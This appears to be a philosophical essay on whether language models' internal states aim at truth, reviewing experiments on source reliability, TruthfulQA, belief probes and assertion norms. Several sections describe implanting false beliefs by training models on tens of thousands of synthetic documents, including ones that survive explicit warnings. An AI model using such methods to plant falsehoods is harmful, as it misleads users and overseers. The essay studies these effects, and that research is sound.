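Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the Brains Blog post, asks how any of this sets a language model apart from a simple industrial controller. People also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and judge whether it has succeeded. Their functions may not differ in kind. A state in a thermostat can have the function of matching the temperature, and we can call that state wrong without supposing that the thermostat understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say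 that having states with content does not entail having a mind or understanding language.

The two kinds of machine are now often parts of one system. Suppose a chatbot has access to a thermometer and tells someone, "It is 19 degrees in the hall." The thermometer's reading has the function of matching the temperature because its makers designed it that way. The chatbot's internal state may have the function of matching the reading, if training rewarded it for reporting such readings correctly. The sentence has the function of giving the reader a true belief because it copies a form that people have used for that purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears the content in systems like this, which may combine a model with search, memory and other tools. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. If the sentence is false, the thermometer might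 be at fault even though the chatbot's internal state matched the reading.

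## What experiments show about how models treat human assertions

Functions depend on history, and two systems with different histories can behave alike. Experiments on how a language model behaves now are therefore only indirect evidence about what its internal states are for.

The most useful experiments separate what is true from what the training text repeats. Suppose a model trains on thousands of documents that assert the same falsehood, each with a warning that its contents are untrue. If the model has states whose function is to match the facts (the truth hypothesis), the warnings should keep the falsehood out of its later answers. If its states are for predicting text and use truth as a clue (the prediction hypothesis), it should output the falsehood where people would have written it and the truth elsewhere. If it reproduces whatever the text often asserts (the frequency hypothesis),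 it should output the falsehood more often the more it was repeated, despite the warnings.

No single result is enough to decide between these. A thing can perform its function badly, so a model that absorbs falsehoods might still have states whose function is to match the facts. And a model that favours accurate sources may do so only because accuracy helps it predict, as in the calculation about Canberra.

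### Learning which source to rely on

Children are less likely to believe a speaker who has called a cup a dog. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for a similar effect in how a model learns from its training text. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with meaningless aliases. Some of the training text consisted of "definitions", such as a statement that the alias *xyz* stood for Cleopatra. The rest consisted of questions and answers about the people behind the aliases, such as what *xyz* did.

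Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the text, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if *xyz* was defined as Cleopatra after the reliable tag, the text gave *xyz*'s occupation as queen.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. Since the tags were random strings, what the model had learned before the experiment could not explain the difference.

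The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition matched the answers. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model followed them even when they were misleading, adopting a wrong definition from the usually reliable source more than a correct one from the other.

This result counts against the frequency hypothesis, because definitions with the two tags were equally common. It also shows that a model can learn to filter definitions in a way that later training does not reward. In the second stage, the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so it gained nothing by treating them differently. It had learned to do so in the first stage, when using the reliable definitions helped it predict the answers.

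However, a source counted as reliable in this experiment if its definitions helped predict other text. Definitions that matched false answers would presumably have produced the same habit. So the result fits the prediction hypothesis best.

It is unclear how far the finding extends. In one test, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. In their standard design, they also could not tell from the network's activity which tag an alias's definition had carried. The model had apparently kept the source's influence without a record of the source, which is in the spirit of Reynolds's prediction that training preserves general patterns better than particulars. The effect grew with model size, and the researchers reproduced it in other language models and in an image classifier, but always with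 artificial data.

### Who seems to be speaking

More realistic documents gave a different result. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each one, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that presented the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For most claims, the retrained model answered questions as if the claim were true, used it in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and kept to it through a debate with another model.

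To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers made several versions of the documents. One mentioned real, well-known people and institutions, another mentioned invented ones, and a third mentioned none. These changes made no difference to how strongly the model took up the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some of the effects, though this also changed much else in the documents. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

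The two experiments may be compatible. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' text, one source fitted everything else and the other conflicted with it, so the tag was informative. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, the claim was the same whoever made it, so the names didn't help the model predict what the next document would contain. Both results suggest that whether a model accepts a claim depends on its agreement with the rest of the text, which may be the only sign of reliability available to a model trained only on text.

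### Documents that declare themselves false

Someone who is taken in by 40,000 forged documents may be a good judge of truth with bad evidence. Telling the reader that the documents are forged is a more revealing test. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false.

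The warnings weakened the model's uptake of blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its uptake of more plausible claims. The model could understand the warnings, because it easily recognized that a document was untrustworthy when the researchers showed it one and asked.

Penman's *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar result in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. One set of documents, from earlier work by Mayne and colleagues, described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Notices before and after each document stated emphatically that none of it had happened. After training on these and three other collections, the model identified the claims as fictional in only about 9 per cent of its answers, compared with an average of about 15 per cent over the four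 collections without the notices. The difference may be noise, since one of the underlying figures was uncertain by 20 points either way, but there is no sign that the notices helped.

Penman also shows that the model can learn a claim as fiction. A small additional network, trained for the purpose, adjusted the changes to the model's weights as it learned from documents without notices. The model then labelled the claims fictional in about 91 per cent of its answers, and its scores on general tests did not fall. The model can therefore store what a document describes together with the information that it is invented, but ordinary training doesn't produce this result. Penman guesses that one reason is that a notice makes up a small share of the tokens in a document. Another may be that the loss is nearly the same either way, since a model that has absorbed the story as fact can predict the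 documents about as well as one that has absorbed it as fiction.

This is strong evidence against the truth hypothesis, at least for training on documents. A state whose function is to match the facts ought to respond to clear evidence that a claim is false, and the model could use the warnings as evidence when asked. A defender could reply that people have a similar weakness. Repetition makes a statement seem truer to us, sometimes even when we know better, and yet few philosophers infer that human beliefs don't have the function of being true. But the human effect is modest. People who read many detective novels, for example, don't come to believe the murders happened.

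Slocum and colleagues found one kind of training that did keep the falsehoods out of the model's ordinary answers. They trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction saying that certain facts were false and that the model had to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model's answers no longer reflected those claims. They suggest that the training changed whatever part of the network handles role-play. The same instruction at the top of a document worked only partly. Training the model to speak in a role therefore protected its ordinary answers much more than labelling text as false did. This difference is hard to explain by frequency alone, since the false claims were present in every case, and it suggests that the model learns what a certain kind of speaker says.

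### Sources in the prompt

A claim in a model's prompt can also affect its answers without changing its weights. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models revised their answers when a user told them that a particular source had made a claim. The size of the revision had almost no correlation with the source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07).

Part of the trouble was that the models judged the sources poorly. When the prompt made them rate each source before revising, their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but still at only 0.089 with the sources' actual reliability. The models were therefore using their judgments of reliability to some extent. The design may also have made them look worse than they are, because a user's report of what a source said is hearsay, which a cautious reader might discount whatever the source.

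*The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarize a subject from two texts in the prompt, one attributed to an authority such as Encyclopaedia Britannica or the New York Times and the other to Reddit, and told them to ignore the unreliable one. Another language model graded the summaries and judged that the unreliable text had influenced between 57 and 87 per cent of those written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Newer models have since replaced all four.

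These two studies offer little support for any of the hypotheses. If a model was good at predicting how a careful person would respond to a claim, its responses should have depended on who made the claim, because a careful person's would.

### Popular errors and truthful speakers

The best-known test of whether models repeat human mistakes is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, one question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a popular but mistaken answer is that you will get arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people.

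Larger models generally did worse on the test. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 per cent less truthful than a similar model with 125 million. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of similar form, so they were not simply worse at answering questions. Some of the result arises because the test counts answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful, and small models often gave uninformative answers. The researchers also dropped many of the questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered its score in particular.

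Even with these reservations, the result is what the prediction hypothesis predicts. People often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a better predictor is more likely to answer a question about knuckles that way. If the truth hypothesis were right, we would expect larger models to answer more accurately, since they had more of the information needed to do so.

By contrast, the later *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found that bigger and newer models were better at moving towards the truth when they revised an answer, and at defending an answer that was already right, though no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Penman reports that Qwen3-8B scored 70 per cent on TruthfulQA before further training, but researchers now score the test in several ways, so the figure may not be comparable with GPT-3's. Newer models have also had much more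 post-training, some of which rewards correct answers. If this explains the improvement, it fits the view that a function can come from later training even if pretraining doesn't supply it.

Nitish Joshi and colleagues, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024), suggested how a model trained to predict text could give truthful answers. Some writers of the training text, such as encyclopaedia editors and scientists, tend to be right on many subjects, write in similar styles and associate with similar people. A model could learn a "truthful persona", a representation of this type of writer, and use it to predict what such a writer would say about something new.

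"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" reports two findings about existing models. Before a model generated an answer, a probe of its internal activity could predict whether the answer would be truthful. And after training on a set of true answers, a model became more truthful on subjects that the set didn't cover. The paper also describes networks trained on artificial arithmetic text by several "speakers", some of whom calculated correctly and some of whom did not. These networks carried truthfulness over from one speaker to another only if the truthful speakers in the training text shared a way of getting their answers.

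On this account, the model represents truth as a trait of certain writers. The account also explains why the "pretend" training had so little effect on the model's normal answers. That training taught the model what somebody else would say. The account is a version of the prediction hypothesis, and it implies that a model will be no more accurate than the most careful writers in its training data. But post-training that rewards correct answers could give a truthful persona a truth-directed function.

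### Signals of truth inside a model

A model might output a falsehood while internally representing it as false, much as an actor can say a line he knows is untrue. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose criteria for detecting this from the network's activity. They are looking for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark, along with other information, to select its output. Psychologists and economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model gains nothing from winning, so researchers have to examine its internal activity.

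Like Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein think a model trained only to predict text could still track the truth as a means of predicting text. On the historical theory, tracking the truth would be a function of a state only if it helped explain why the state persists.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: the signal marks true sentences as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects that the model's training covered.
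2. Coherence: the marks fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out true.
3. Uniformity: the same signal works on different subjects.
4. Use: the signal makes a difference to the output.

A probe can easily meet the first standard and fail the others. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier found that probes which separated true sentences from false ones often failed on sentences containing "not". Such a probe has presumably learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences, such as how often their words appear together.

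Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare the claims they had implanted with facts the model had already learned. The model's internal activity was similar for most implanted claims and learned facts, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity, remained distinguishable. When the researchers wrote a false claim into the prompt, the model often used it in its answers. However, its activity still differed from its activity for learned facts, and it stopped asserting the claim under pressure.

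The signal seems to have followed claims that were consistent across the training documents, except where a claim conflicted with a great deal of other text. It did not simply follow the model's current output or the claims in the prompt. Nor did it follow the truth, since training on false documents changed the signal while the facts stayed the same.

It is also doubtful that the model met the standard of coherence. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as an error when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. There is some behavioural evidence of uniformity, since claims the model learned from English documents appeared just as strongly in its answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

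Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up in Qwen3-8B. These words came up much more when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. After training on documents that asserted one false claim, the model no longer showed this signal for that claim, though it still did for other false claims.

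They then trained a single model on documents about up to 10,000 invented falsehoods. Each document was preceded by a marked field stating the claim it would treat as true. Some fields held true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. When the field held a new falsehood that had not appeared in training, the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. It rarely used words for falsehood. It used them more often when the same falsehood appeared elsewhere in the prompt, though still less often than the original model did.

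The new claims were equally false inside and outside the field. The difference was that, in training, the text after the field had always agreed with its contents. The signal for falsehood therefore seems to track whether the text that follows will treat something as false, which is what Millikan's test suggested a base model's states would be about. The method has weaknesses. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model and then applied it to the retrained ones, and where a model did not accept a falsehood, they measured its activity on text that another model had generated. The lens also detects only certain words. None of these measurements tests whether the signal affects the output, so they do not show whether it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

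The best evidence that such signals can be useful comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study of ways to make a model's long answers more accurate. Training the model on its own outputs, filtered by its internal judgments of which were true, often worked better than training it on verified facts, and the improvement carried over to all three subject areas in the study. The judgments must therefore be right often enough to be useful. However, such a filter may mostly select what is familiar to the model, and the study raises the worry that training on correct but unfamiliar material can lead a model to make things up. The filter's success also doesn't show that the model uses the signal when answering, because the researchers used the signal to choose the training data. But the procedure does select slightly for such use, since it keeps the outputs that the signal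 marked as true.

### What models expect of a speaker

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. But it is absurd to say, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942, and they are a good test of what a model has learned about assertion, as opposed to the content of sentences. *Assertion and Belief* tested 12 models on them: 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5.

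The models first judged whether Moore's sentences made sense, using 200 statements about things such as whether a gate was closed. They rated these sentences between ordinary sentences and outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models had not merely memorized a phrase. When a speaker called Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted it more often, by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. The same setting raised acceptance of an already coherent sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The larger rise for Moore's sentences therefore came from the difference between reading and asserting.

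A harder test measured which norm the models expect a speaker to follow. The researchers described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing, such as asserting something, reading aloud or teasing a friend. They drew these situations from the models' own suggestions about why Robin might have spoken. For each situation, a model rated how likely she was to say each of four things: that something was so, that it was not so, that she didn't know, and that it was so but she didn't believe it.

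The researchers compared these ratings with four candidate speakers. One says anything that is literally true. Another does the same when she makes assertions, but when she is doing something else, such as reading aloud, she follows the rules of that activity. The other two add a norm for assertion. One asserts only what she has good evidence for, and the other asserts only what she believes. The paper's skywalk example shows how the rules differ. The table gives what each rule allows Robin to assert about the skywalk's safety, supposing that it is in fact safe.

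| Robin's situation | Assert only what is true | Assert only what your evidence supports | Assert only what you believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has checked it and believes that it is safe | "It is safe" | "It is safe" | "It is safe" |
| She has no evidence and no view | "It is safe" | Nothing either way | Nothing either way |
| She has evidence that it is safe but can't shake the feeling that it isn't, and believes the feeling | "It is safe" | "It is safe" | "It is not safe" |

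The models' ratings depended on more than whether a statement was true. No model expected Robin to assert something she had no view about, even when it was true. With or without reasoning, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models agreed most with the norm of belief, under which speakers assert what they believe. In the case in the last row, almost every model expected Robin to say that the skywalk was not safe, although this was false and went against her evidence. With reasoning on, the K2 models agreed equally well with the norms of belief and evidence.

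We would expect this result from a system that had learned to predict people. The truth affects what a writer says only through what the writer believes, so a model that must predict the careless atlas as well as the careful one needs to represent belief. The finding favours the prediction hypothesis only weakly, because a person with truth-directed beliefs of their own would also expect Robin to say what she thinks, and so would give the same ratings. The ratings concern Robin's assertions, and a model could expect her to follow a norm of belief whatever norm, if any, applies to its own answers.

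The study also gives a reason to doubt that the models derive their judgments from an understanding of speakers. The researchers separately asked each model which situations Robin might have been in when she said one of Moore's sentences. A model that was reasoning about her should have named only situations in which it had rated her as likely to say such a thing, but most of the models also named others. Without reasoning, the models named between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations that their own ratings had ruled out, depending on the family. With reasoning, they named between 27 and 58 per cent.

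The researchers then classified the steps in 1,741 written chains of reasoning. When the sentence had no context, 70 per cent of the chains went from a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, straight to the conclusion that the sentence made no sense. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their chains in some settings. No chain used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly assert. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the pattern suggests that the models had learned what philosophers say about the sentence and were repeating it.
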